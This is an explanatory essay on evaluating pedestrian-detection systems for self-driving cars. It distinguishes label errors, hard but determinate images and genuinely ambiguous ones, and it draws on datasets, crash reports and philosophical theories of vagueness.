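# Ambiguous Perceptual Inputs and Hard but Determinate Ones

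## What it means for a perception system to be wrong

A perception system turns sensor data, such as images from a car's windscreen camera, into a description of the surroundings. The software that plans the car's path uses that description, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it. Developers therefore test such systems on images that people have already labelled, and count how often the system disagrees with the labels. This count is harder to interpret than to produce, because its meaning depends on how people chose the labels and whether the images allowed an answer at all.

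### What the system puts out and what people write down

An image classifier is the simplest kind of perception system. It takes a whole image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, which means fitting a program to examples that people have labelled. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay on perception in self-driving cars, gives the example of a few hundred thousand images with buses and as many similar ones without. Developers train the classifier on most of these and keep about a tenth for testing. The method works very well if there are enough images and the labels are right. The essay also lists pictures whose right label is unclear, including a drawing of a bus and a lone wheel of a type used on both buses and delivery trucks.

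An object detector locates and names objects by outputting a list of rectangles (bounding boxes), each with a class and a confidence score. The developer sets a threshold on the score and discards the boxes below it. A lower threshold keeps more of the boxes around real pedestrians, but also more boxes that mislabel lamp posts and shadows as pedestrians. The output means "no pedestrian" only when the list has no pedestrian box above the threshold.

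The answer that a test treats as correct for an input is the *reference label*. Engineers often call it "ground truth", although the labelling procedure can't guarantee that it is true. People called annotators write reference labels, using a labelling guide that defines the classes. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark of street scenes from 31 European cities. Annotators drew a tight box by hand around every visible person in more than 47,000 images, over 238,000 people in total. Where a parked car hid someone's legs, they estimated where the legs were. A separate team checked the boxes and sent work back if necessary. The target was to keep missed people and boxes with no person in them each within 1% of the total.

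Other projects split annotation into very small questions. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that shows an annotator one cropped object and one question, such as whether the object is a human being, and accepts "yes", "no" or "can't solve". Several annotators answer each question, and the majority answer becomes the label. On crops from EuroCity Persons, 94 annotators gave about a million answers in six days, averaging 0.9 seconds each. In *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, each vehicle gets the class that the most annotators chose. A random draw settles ties, which make up less than 0.5% of cases, so a detector can be marked wrong on one of these vehicles purely by chance.

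### Misses and false alarms

To score a detector, a program compares two lists of boxes, one from the detector and one from the annotators. Two boxes match if they overlap enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Braun and colleagues follow the common choice and count a detection as correct only if its intersection over union with a reference box is above 0.5. A box of exactly the right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width, scores exactly 0.5 and just fails. Each reference box can match only one detection, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error.

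A reference box left without a partner is a *miss* (a false negative), and a detection left without a partner is a *false alarm* (a false positive). *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses the same scheme and treats fewer misses as the main safety-related aim of training. Two rates then summarise the detector at a given threshold:

miss rate = misses / (matches + misses)

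false alarms per image = false alarms / number of images

*Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) defines true positives, false positives, and false negatives only by comparing the system under test with a reference system. A miss is a reference object with no match in the tested system's object list, whether or not anything was actually in the road. In one of Hoss's examples, the detector boxes only the rear end of a truck. This box may overlap too little with the full-length reference box, in which case the truck counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind it. An *apparent failure* is any such disagreement between a system's output and the reference label, whichever is right.

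### Four images and one detector

Take four images from a car's camera.

In the first, a pedestrian in a dark coat walks beside a wall at dusk. The contrast is poor, and someone glancing quickly can miss her, but anyone who looks carefully will see her.

The second image shows a dark upright shape far down the road, a few pixels tall. It could be a person or a post, and enlarging the image adds no detail. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) print a similar crop from EuroCity Persons and conclude that nobody could tell for certain whether it shows a person without further data, such as neighbouring video frames.

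The third is a bus shelter with a life-size poster of a person in it, and nobody waiting.

In the fourth, someone sits astride a stationary scooter with one foot on the footboard and the other near the ground.

Suppose the reference label for all four is "pedestrian". This could happen without much carelessness. An annotator looked carefully at the first image. Ten annotators voted on the distant shape, and six chose "person". The labelling guide required a box around every human figure and didn't cover pictures of people, so the poster got a box too. For the scooter, the guide followed a widespread rule, described by Schwirten and colleagues, that a person with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and otherwise a rider. The annotator judged that the foot was touching the ground.

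If a detector produces no pedestrian box in any of the four, the scoring program records four misses, which count equally toward the miss rate. If the test contained only these four, the miss rate would be 100%.

We have good reason to distrust that figure, because most of it disappears under different labelling rules with the same detector. *CityPersons* (2017), another street-scene benchmark, has annotators mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore. Each such region is an *excluded case*, which the test scores as neither a success nor a failure. Braun and colleagues are stricter. They put depictions of people in a separate class and count a pedestrian box on a poster as a false alarm, so the detector's empty output is correct. They also exclude figures less than 20 pixels tall and any figure whose class is in doubt, so they would exclude the distant shape too.

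Whether the person on the scooter counts as a miss also depends on the labelling rule. Liao and colleagues illustrate a labelling guide with pedestrians as humans with both feet on the ground and motorcyclists as humans with both feet on a two-wheeled vehicle, so a person with one foot on the ground and one on the vehicle is neither. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people through video, includes cyclists and skaters as targets along with pedestrians, so the position of the foot would hardly matter. Under a suitable choice of these published rules, the only remaining miss is the pedestrian in the dark coat.

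The original labels would also give a perfect score to a worse detector that puts a pedestrian box on all four images. The braking software would then have to handle a poster marked as a pedestrian. A developer who trusted the scores would prefer this second detector, and one who tried to repair the first would find that its four misses call for different work. More training images taken at dusk might help with the dark coat. The distant shape requires a sharper camera or a few more seconds of driving towards it. The scooter requires an edit to the labelling guide, and the poster requires no repair to the detector.

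Schwirten and colleagues ask whether a model should be penalised as much for missing a figure that hardly anyone can identify as for missing a plainly recognisable one. Standard scoring penalises both equally unless someone has excluded the doubtful figure beforehand. But an image can be difficult because the answer is easy to overlook, because the pixels do not determine it, or because the class definition does not determine it.

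### A post labelled "person"

A fifth image shows a wooden post at the roadside, close to the camera and in decent light. An annotator in a hurry labelled it "person". The detector correctly outputs no pedestrian box, but this counts as a fifth miss because the reference label is wrong.

This is a *label error*, which means the reference label is wrong about a determinate case, one where a careful observer could find the answer. The distant shape is different because nothing in that image could show the annotators to be wrong, whichever label they choose.

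Established benchmarks contain many label errors. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reports a relabelling of the Caltech pedestrian benchmark that corrected errors such as boxes with no person in them and people with no box. If annotators overlook a real pedestrian, he has no reference box, and a detector that finds him is marked as having raised a false alarm.

The effect on test results can be very large. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four datasets. On KITTI, a driving benchmark from 2012, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. They scored the same detectors against the old and new labels using average precision, a summary measure on which 100 is perfect. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes its classes as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because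 many detections previously counted as false alarms now matched a labelled object. RT-DETR, which they had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3.

After relabelling, one detector's 49-point lead on KITTI became a 12-point lead for the other. KITTI is the extreme case, and the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable across the four datasets. Some of the added labels don't correct mistakes, because the new annotators also labelled regions that the old ones had deliberately left blank. That change of rules may explain part of the swing.

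### Keeping the votes

A single reference label throws away the votes behind it. A *soft label* keeps them, as a distribution over the classes, usually the shares of annotators who chose each one. For the distant shape, six votes for "person" and four for "post" give

person 0.6, post 0.4

whereas the majority rule gives "person", exactly as it would after ten votes out of ten. Soft labels can also bring a label error to light. If nine more annotators look at the roadside post and all of them choose "post", the share for "person" drops to 0.1 and the original label looks like the slip it was.

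However, a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI by putting short questions to eleven annotators each. With eleven answers on whether an object was a pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval for the share of yes answers was on average 0.41 wide, which is wide enough to run from fairly doubtful to nearly certain. With about 48 answers per object, spread over two questions, it narrowed to 0.24. On average, the shares did reflect real doubt. Where experts had answered "maybe" to whether a box contained a pedestrian, the mean soft label was 0.48.

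In the same recheck, the number of overlooked pedestrians depended heavily on the cut-off. The recheck covered 1,497 images in which the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. Outside the regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled, it found 341 overlooked pedestrians with a soft-label cut-off of 0.5 and 121 with a cut-off of 0.8. Some of the 220 that met only the lower cut-off are presumably people the original annotators should have boxed. Others may be distant shapes that should not count as overlooked pedestrians.

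Votes alone cannot distinguish ambiguous images from hard but determinate ones. When four people out of ten dissent, the image may not contain the answer, or those four may have looked at the dark coat for less than a second. The detector in the example has five misses, and the miss rate counts them all equally, so a tester still has to work out which ones reveal something about the system.

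## Three reasons an image can be difficult to label

A camera projects a three-dimensional street onto a flat sensor, so different streets can produce the same picture. According to *Computer vision is badly defined*, a graduate course at Harvard opened with a lecture called "the ill-posed inverse problem". The problem is to infer facts about the three-dimensional scene from the flat picture, and it is ill-posed because the picture alone may not determine the answer. The dark coat, the distant shape and the scooter differ in whether the picture determines the answer and whether the labelling guide defines one.

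### Situations and labelling rules

Let x be the input, and let S(x) be the set of situations that could have produced it. A situation is a full description of what was in front of the camera, including details the picture doesn't show, such as what stood behind a parked van. One of these situations, s\*, is the actual one. A labelling rule L assigns a label to some situations but not to others.

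- An input is *determinate* if L assigns the same label to every situation in S(x). It is *hard but determinate* if many observers or systems still get that label wrong.
- An input is *underdetermined* if L assigns a label to s\*, but other situations in S(x) get a different label or none.
- An input is a *borderline case* if L assigns no label to s\*.

The picture taken at dusk is determinate because every ordinary situation that could have produced it has a woman walking beside a wall. It is hard because people who glance at it miss her. The distant shape is underdetermined because either a person or a post could have produced it, and the rule has a label for each. The term *ambiguous inputs* covers both underdetermined inputs and borderline cases.

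A tester can't always tell from the image alone whether an input is underdetermined or a borderline case, because the difference depends on s\*. The distant shape might turn out to be a person with one foot on a scooter, a case the guide has no label for. Until the tester learns what the shape is, they know only that the input is ambiguous.

The reason an image is difficult to label depends on the rule as much as on the picture, and three published rules each put the scooter image in a different category. The one-foot rule that Schwirten and colleagues describe gives the man on the scooter a label whether or not his shoe touches the road, but the photograph shows only that the shoe is close, so the image is underdetermined. The guide that Liao and colleagues use as an illustration has no label for someone with only one foot on the vehicle, so under that guide the image is a borderline case.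 *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), which proposes a way to write down what annotators must do, includes a sample specification that defines a rider as any person on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard. If the man's scooter is an e-scooter, he is a rider under that definition, so the image is determinate and the reference label "pedestrian" was wrong.

Two labeling rules can also conflict even when neither has a gap. Skateboarders are riders in the DARS sample, but they are pedestrians in the street-scene dataset of Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, according to *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025). A skateboarder in plain view is unambiguous under either rule, but a detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other will appear to make errors that are unrelated to how well it detects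 what is in the image.

Labels can be inconsistent even when a rule covers the case. Vats and colleagues show a scene from the Waymo data in which the annotators followed a guideline at one moment and broke it a little later. The guideline applies to both moments, so one of the labels is an error. Such errors were common enough that they hand-picked 101 samples that followed the guidelines and tested their method on those.

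### The perfect replica

The definition of a determinate input has an obvious problem. It requires the same label in every situation that could have produced the image, but a good enough wax figure on a hidden trolley could have produced the picture taken at dusk. Because a wax figure is not a person, the rule would assign different labels across S(x), and the image would be underdetermined. The same argument applies to almost any photograph of a person. If the argument is right, there are no hard but determinate inputs, and the developer of a detector that misses a pedestrian in broad daylight can always answer that the image was underdetermined.

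Excluding impossible situations doesn't help, because wax figures are possible. They are also rare, and the definition can take account of that. Fix an operating environment E, such as public roads in European cities, and a small threshold δ. An input is then determinate if there is some label y for which

P(L(s) = y | x, E) ≥ 1 − δ

and underdetermined if no label reaches that level although the rule covers the actual situation. The wax figure remains among the possibilities, but it now carries only as much weight as its probability.

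Bayes' rule shows where that probability comes from:

P(replica | x, E) / P(person | x, E) = [P(x | replica, E) / P(x | person, E)] × [P(replica | E) / P(person | E)]

A perfect replica produces the same images as a person, equally often, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after seeing the picture are the same as the odds in the environment. Suppose that one in a million human figures on European roads is a perfect replica. The chance that the woman in the dark coat is a replica is then also about one in a million. This is below a δ of one in a thousand, so the image is determinate. If the same picture came from a test track where half the figures are perfect replicas, the chance that she is a person would be one half, and the image would be underdetermined.

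Dummies are the norm in some places. Fortune (2022) reports a night-time test of automatic emergency braking by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, which put dummies where pedestrians might be. More than half of the 23 cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late. People also make mistakes when they assume the wrong environment. A Hong Kong YouTuber with over 250,000 subscribers claimed that a clip showed a car running over a real person, but Annie Lab's *Electric car testing video in China shows a dummy, not a human* (2024) identified it as footage from a car website's braking tests. The YouTuber's reading would have been sensible on an ordinary road.

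This reply preserves the distinction, but "determinate" no longer means that the image guarantees the answer. Once in a million times the woman is made of wax, and every careful observer who answers "person" is wrong through no fault of their own. The tester also has to choose the threshold. An image that makes "pedestrian" 99.5% probable is determinate with δ at one in a hundred and underdetermined with δ at one in a thousand. Hard but determinate inputs therefore shade into underdetermined ones.

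The tester also has to choose how to describe the environment. "European cities" and "a shopping street with mannequins outside the doors" can both be true descriptions of where a photograph was taken, but they imply different odds that a motionless figure is a mannequin. Testers seldom have counts of lifelike figures for either environment, so the probabilities are estimates. The main protection against abuse is to state E and δ before looking at the failures. Otherwise, a developer could explain away a miss by choosing a stricter threshold afterwards.

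Engineers who measure physical quantities already make a similar concession. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, cite the international guide on measurement uncertainty, which treats accuracy as only a qualitative idea because the true value is generally unknowable. Engineers who follow the guide report the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity. Czarnecki and Salay want to treat perception the same way and set the permitted uncertainty for each driving situation according to the crash risk. The situations come from the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to work. A tester who follows this approach can take E from the operational design domain and justify δ without relying on the results.

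Some replicas are too common for any threshold to exclude. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) defines a traffic sign as the front of a sign that a state or city authority installed to inform road users. A supermarket can buy the same model of stop sign for its car park. The two signs look identical but get different labels because the definition depends on who installed them, which a photograph rarely shows. If the photograph has no other clue to who installed the sign, the label is underdetermined.

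### What would settle the matter

Nobody can list the members of S(x) for a real photograph, but a tester can more practically ask what it would take to find the answer.

An input is determinate if examining the same picture more closely is enough to label it, even if that means enlarging it, brightening it, or asking someone more experienced. It is underdetermined if the tester needs a different observation, such as the next video frame or a distance measurement. It is a borderline case if every relevant observation would still leave the label unsettled, so that labeling it requires a decision about the category.

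Under the guide with the gap, the tester could not settle the scooter's label even by standing next to the man and measuring the height of his shoe above the road to the millimetre, because the guide has no label for that case. (Philosophers of vagueness dispute whether such a question might still have a correct answer, but the annotator needs a rule either way.) The people who maintain the guide have to choose a label, and whether they choose well depends on what the label is for. In the DARS sample, for instance, annotators add an extra mark to a rider who uses a wheelchair, because the software that predicts speeds has to treat wheelchairs as exceptions.

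Schwirten and colleagues observe that one can't always determine objectively whether a label is correct. This is true of both kinds of ambiguous input, but somebody could have checked what the distant shape was by walking down the road to look at it.

Looking longer at an image can mislead, because people who stare at a few grey pixels for a minute may talk themselves into seeing a head and shoulders, and may even agree with each other. A useful check is to ask whether the picture would have looked different if the object had been a post. A careful observer of the woman in the dark coat can point to the outline of a sleeve or the gap between her legs. If nobody can point to such a cue in the distant shape, the people who agree on "person" are all guessing.

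The test also depends on what counts as the input. A second frame x′ can only rule situations out, so the situations that fit both frames are a subset of those that fit the first:

S(x, x′) ⊆ S(x)

As a car drives towards a shape at 50 km/h, the shape grows from 10 pixels tall at 150 metres to 15 pixels tall at 100 metres in 3.6 seconds. By then the shape may also have taken a step. An input can therefore be underdetermined as a single image but determinate as a short video, so anyone who calls an input underdetermined should always state how many frames the system had.

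When probabilities are used instead of sets, extra frames can also make a label less certain. A figure at the roadside may look 99.9% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame, but noticeably less likely after it has stood completely still for ten seconds.

Test datasets often contain less than the camera recorded. For EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues filmed at 20 frames a second and kept every eightieth frame, or one every four seconds. The test omits the 79 frames in between, which a detector in the car could have used. They also converted the colours from 16 bits to 8, partly so that others could compare the images with older datasets. This reduces 65,536 possible levels to 256, so two slightly different shades of near-black can become identical. In an unlucky case, a dark coat in front of a dark wall would be visible in the original recording but not in the published image.

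Other sensors rule out other situations. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) describes LLVIP, a dataset of infrared and visible-light images of pedestrians, filmed between 6 and 10 in the evening. A warm body can stand out from a cold wall in infrared even if both look black in an ordinary photo. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can show whether a shape is flat.

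The annotator may have had better sensor data than the system under test. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* requires annotations to rely on synchronised sensor data, with the lidar points aligned to the camera frames. Suppose an annotator used the lidar to establish that a distant shape was a person, but the detector had only the camera image. The reference label is correct and the detector missed a real person, but its input was underdetermined because nobody could have reliably identified the person from that image alone. The miss could still cause harm, so the car needs a better sensor or a more cautious response to unclear shapes.

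### The poster on the bus shelter

Whether the poster is ambiguous depends on how far away it is and what the image shows of it, so it does not automatically belong under "no fact of the matter". *MOTChallenge* does put photographs of people, along with reflections and mannequins, among classes it describes as including ambiguous cases, and its scoring penalises neither finding them nor missing them.

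From ten metres away, with the metal frame and the glare on the glass in view, everyone can see that the poster is printed paper and not a person. The labelling guide in the earlier example required a box around every human figure and did not mention pictures. If "human figure" could reasonably include a picture of a human, the guide has no settled label for the poster, so the poster is a borderline case. But the only open question is what the guide's writers want annotators to do. They could settle it by adding the word "live", as the DARS sample does when it defines a pedestrian as "any live person on foot", or by listing exclusions, as Waymo does for mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, reflections and other things. Under either rule, the image is determinate and a pedestrian box on the poster is an error.

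*CityPersons* and *WiderPerson* (2019), a pedestrian dataset of crowded scenes, both exclude posters from scoring. This doesn't make a poster any more like a person, but it does mean that a detector that mistakes every poster for a pedestrian would score no worse for it on such a test.

From 150 metres, the poster's frame may be too thin to show, leaving only an upright human outline in a bus shelter. A person waiting for a bus could produce the same pixels. This image is underdetermined, and the probability of each label depends on how often people and posters appear in bus shelters, where both are common. Driving closer for a few seconds would resolve the ambiguity. A lidar with enough resolution would also resolve it, because the points on a poster lie in a plane.

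At intermediate distances, the image may contain cues that the figure is on a poster, even though the detector doesn't use them. The frame may be visible, the head may be twice the size of a real one, or the feet may end well above the pavement. A careful observer can tell it's a poster, so a pedestrian box here is a mistake on a hard but determinate input and shouldn't be excused as a case of ambiguity.

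A mistake of this general sort has caused a crash. In May 2024 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto said that the driver-assistance system of one of its L9 Pro cars had mistaken a truck pictured on a roadside billboard for a real truck parked ahead. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that the car braked on a highway in Hubei province and the vehicle behind ran into it. The Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) adds that the owner had minor injuries to his hands and face. The news service Yicai reports that the police held him fully responsible. It also mentions an earlier accident in May 2023, when a Li Auto L7 made an emergency stop for a picture of a runner.

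Li Auto called the L9 Pro's reaction an error, and there is some reason to think that the input was determinate. An engineer who works on automated driving told 海峡都市报 that a system can rule out some false detections of this sort by checking whether the object's lowest point is too high to be on the ground. The newspaper describes the billboard as high up ahead. If the camera frames confirm that the pictured truck's wheels were above the road, a careful observer would have seen that it was not parked on the highway. The second sensor, a millimetre-wave radar, may have contributed little, since the expert whom Yicai consulted said that such radar is less sensitive to stationary objects, which would include a parked truck.

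The same is true of depicted signs. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that an owner traced his car's repeated braking to a stop sign printed on a billboard. Under the Cityscapes definition, the printed sign is clearly not a traffic sign, because no authority put it there to direct traffic. Whether a given frame was underdetermined or the system overlooked something depends only on the distance and the visible cues.

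### Something behind a parked car

Suppose a dark, rounded shape shows above the bonnet of a parked car. It could be the top of a child's head or a rubbish bag on a wall behind the car. Annotators may disagree about which it is, but there is a right answer. Anyone who walked around the car would know it, and so would the driver a second later if a child stepped out. The shape is underdetermined, and a tester who treated it as a borderline case would look for a better definition of "pedestrian", which would not help identify the shape.

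Czarnecki and Salay separate these problems in their list of what makes perception uncertain. They class distance, poor light and objects in the way, which limit what any observer can see, as situational uncertainty, and definitions that different people read differently as conceptual uncertainty. They recommend expert review and more feedback from labellers for conceptual uncertainty, and would assess the effects of distance and occlusion through testing.

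Even when there is a fact about what a shape is, the labelling guide may not cover it. If the child behind the car is sitting on the kerb, a rule that covers only people who walk, run or stand may have no label for her. *CityPersons* avoids this with separate categories for sitting people and for people in unusual postures.

Suppose the rounded shape is instead a hand resting on the roof of the car, with skin and fingernails clearly visible. The image is then determinate for whether a person is there, because hands are attached to people, apart from very rare exceptions that the threshold allows for. It may well still be hard, since a hand is small and detectors learn mostly from whole bodies. The same image is underdetermined for whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider, because the hand could belong to someone standing beside the car or to a cyclist leaning on it.

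The image also doesn't determine the box. Braun and colleagues ask annotators to estimate the full extent of a partly hidden person, but they can infer little about the rest of the body from a hand. Suppose the annotator imagines a standing adult and draws a box 180 pixels tall, while the detector outputs an 80-pixel-tall box that would fit someone crouching. If the boxes are equally wide and the small one lies inside the large one, their intersection over union is 80/180, or about 0.44, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. The scoring program then records a miss and a false alarm, even though both boxes mark a person behind the car.

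*WiderPerson* puts partially visible people in a separate class. For ordinary pedestrians and riders, its annotators mark the top of the head and the middle of the feet, and a program draws a box from those two points with a fixed ratio of width to height. When only a person's hand is visible, annotators can't mark either point.

### Reflections and mannequins

In an image of a shop window, a woman seems to be standing inside the shop. She may be inside, or she may be on the pavement, out of the camera's view, and reflected in the glass. The image may not show which. Waymo's guidelines exclude both reflections and people indoors, so the label is the same either way, and the image is determinate even if nobody can tell where she is. The DARS sample's definition of a pedestrian has no exception for people indoors, so a woman inside the shop counts but a reflection doesn't. Under that definition,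 the same image is underdetermined.

If the window frame and doubled outlines clearly show that she is a reflection, a box on the glass is a determinate error. The annotators make this error too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* lists reflections on car bodies, passengers behind bus windows and people on posters that EuroCity Persons labels as distant groups of people. These are label errors, since the dataset's rules put reflections and posters in a separate class.

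A reflection of a pedestrian, unlike a poster of one, indicates that a real person is nearby. A careful driver would slow down on seeing it, even though "no pedestrian at this spot" can be the right label.

A mannequin outside a clothes shop resembles the poster in most respects. Up close, the seam at the wrist and the blank face show that it is a mannequin, but from far enough away the image doesn't determine whether it is a mannequin or a person. Settling the question takes a different observation than for the poster, because lidar distinguishes a person from a flat picture more easily than from a solid figure of the same size. The tester would need an infrared image, or enough frames to see whether the figure moves.

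The crash-test dummy is a mannequin for which both the environment and the rule change. Under the DARS definition, none of the dummies in footage from the IIHS test would count as pedestrians, because none of them is alive. A detector that ignored every dummy would have a perfect score, but the car would hit the dummy and fail the braking test. The people who run that test want the car to treat a dummy as a pedestrian. The dummy isn't ambiguous under either rule, but a test result means little until someone specifies which rule applies.

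## Whether borderline cases have a correct answer

Once someone has chosen a rule, the dummy has a label, but the man with one foot on his scooter may still have none. Philosophers disagree about whether any label is correct for him before someone extends the rule, though it is natural to think that none is.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We are reluctant to say yes or no. We are also reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because we don't know. Dorr suggests that our reluctance about the glass doesn't come from ignorance, because someone who knew all the relevant facts would be just as reluctant.

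The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* similarly separates two kinds of borderline case. A relative borderline case is one that a particular method can't settle but another might. For example, a mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, and then find out by calculating his body mass index. The distant shape is also a relative borderline case. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. The dispute is over whether absolute borderline cases have answers that nobody can find or no answers at all.

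### From walking to riding

Suppose a man walks beside a scooter with his hands on the handlebars. He sets one foot on the footboard, gradually shifts his weight onto it, then lifts his other foot and rides. Let situation n be the moment when the scooter carries n/10 per cent of his weight, so n runs from 0 to 1,000. If he weighs 70 kilograms, each step moves another 70 grams onto the scooter. Scales record the weight throughout, so nobody lacks any relevant fact. Let P(n) be the statement "the man in situation n is a pedestrian".

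1. P(0).
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if P(n), then P(n + 1).
3. Therefore, P(1000).

The conclusion is false because the man is riding by then. But the first premise is plainly true, and the second is hard to deny, since a difference of 70 grams can't turn a pedestrian into a rider. The same reasoning in reverse implies that a man who is only walking beside a scooter is riding it.

Arguments like this are called sorites paradoxes, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Eubulides is usually credited with the first one, in the fourth century BC, and the standard example is the question of how many grains of wheat make a heap.

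It doesn't help to say that the ends of the series are clear and that there is simply no sharp line between them. Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, writes this position out as a single statement, which for the scooter is

P(0) ∧ ¬P(1000) ∧ ¬(P(0) ∧ ¬P(1)) ∧ … ∧ ¬(P(999) ∧ ¬P(1000))

This is a contradiction in classical logic. P(0) and the first denial of a sharp line imply P(1), P(1) and the second denial imply P(2), and so on up to P(1000), but the statement also includes not-P(1000).

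Frege and Russell held that logic does not apply to vague words. Peter Unger once argued that words such as "heap" apply to nothing, so he would reject the first premise. Most philosophers instead reject the second premise, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

### A boundary that nobody can find

In *Vagueness*, Williamson (1994) holds that if someone takes a heap of sand apart one grain at a time, it stops being a heap at one particular grain, although nobody can find out which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. On this view, the second premise is false because the scooter series has a last pedestrian, say in situation 412, and the man in situation 413 is not a pedestrian.

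Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin for error. Our grasp of a word like "pedestrian" is inexact, so we know that it applies to a case only if it also applies to cases that differ very slightly. Otherwise, we are right only by luck. Suppose the man in situation 412 is a pedestrian, but the man in situation 413, which differs very slightly, is not. An annotator who believes that the man in 412 is a pedestrian is right, but she doesn't know it.

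The most serious objection is that nothing seems able to put the boundary at 412. Words get their meaning from how people use them, and nobody uses "pedestrian" as if 70 grams mattered. Williamson replies that use does fix the boundary, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. But we could check an account of how use fixes boundaries only by seeing whether it gives the right ones, and we can't know which those are. The theory is consistent and keeps classical logic intact, but accepting it means accepting a great deal that nobody could ever check.

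Critics also ask what determines whether "he is a pedestrian" is true if speakers are equally unwilling to assert it and to deny it. Williamson answers that the sentence is false by default, unless the way speakers use its words makes it true. If speakers hesitate just as much over "rider", then "he is a rider" would seem to be false as well. The hidden correct answer would then be "neither", and an annotator who had to choose one of the two classes would be wrong either way.

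In *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015) doubt that such a boundary could be unknowable. They describe someone who consistently sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into those close to 1 and the rest. This person must have a cut-off, and an experimenter can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten questions would be enough to find a similarly consistent annotator's boundary in the scooter series, because the boundary has 1,000 possible positions and ten two-way answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

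However, this finds only one annotator's cut-off, while Williamson's boundary belongs to a language that millions of people share. If one annotator switches at 30% and another at 60%, measuring them more precisely won't show which of them is right. Real annotators are also less consistent. Diana Raffman and two psychologists found that when people switched category partway along a series and then went back, they put some items in the new category that they had earlier put in the old one. Because people change their answers, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov extend their account to the probability of each answer. The share of "pedestrian" answers then follows a curve from nearly 100% to nearly zero, and somebody still has to choose which point on the curve counts as the boundary.

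### Degrees of truth and acceptable lines

Degree theorists replace the hidden boundary with a slope. A statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and a simple scheme gives P(n) the degree 1 − n/1000. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement of the form "if A, then B", where A has degree a and B has degree b, has the degree

min(1, 1 − a + b)

Each step in the second premise is therefore true to degree 0.999. The premise is very nearly true, which explains why we find it convincing, but over a thousand steps the shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, the difference between complete truth and complete falsehood.

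The source of the degrees of truth is not obvious. The share of votes in a soft label isn't always a degree of truth, because a soft label of 0.6 for the distant shape records guesses about something that is entirely a person or entirely a post.

Compound statements cause a worse problem. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of A's degree and B's degree. Halfway along the series, "he is a pedestrian" and "he is a rider" could each have degree 0.5, so "he is both a pedestrian and a rider" would also get 0.5. But that statement should be plainly false, because the classes exclude each other. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, truth and logic*, calls such logical relations between borderline statements penumbral connections, and criticises extended truth tables for failing to respect them. The problem also affects logics with just one value between true and false, which otherwise suit requirements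 that can be satisfied, violated or undecided. Dorothy Edgington avoids it with a degree theory in which the degree of a compound statement doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts.

On Fine's own proposal, supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the line can acceptably be drawn anywhere between 5% and 90% of the man's weight. The man in situation 0 is a pedestrian wherever the line is drawn. The man in situation 500 is a pedestrian on some choices and not on others, so there is no fact of the matter about whether he is one. "He is both a pedestrian and a rider" is false on every choice, as it should be.

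The second premise is false too, because every acceptable line separates some pair of neighbours. But no single step is false. The step from 500 to 501 fails only if the line falls exactly there, so it is neither true nor false. Supervaluationists must therefore accept that the series has a last pedestrian, although it is not true of any particular situation that the pedestrian in it is the last. They reply that a sharp boundary would require this to be true of some particular situation. Many critics think supervaluationists still accept the sharp boundary they claim to deny, since "there is a last pedestrian" sounds exactly like the epistemicist's claim.

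Fine has since changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2020 that a single case can be borderline only in relation to a range of cases, not by itself. Holliday explains that this approach requires giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that "P or not P" always holds. If Fine is right, a tester who marks one photograph as borderline should also specify the series of cases it belongs to.

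### One foot on the ground

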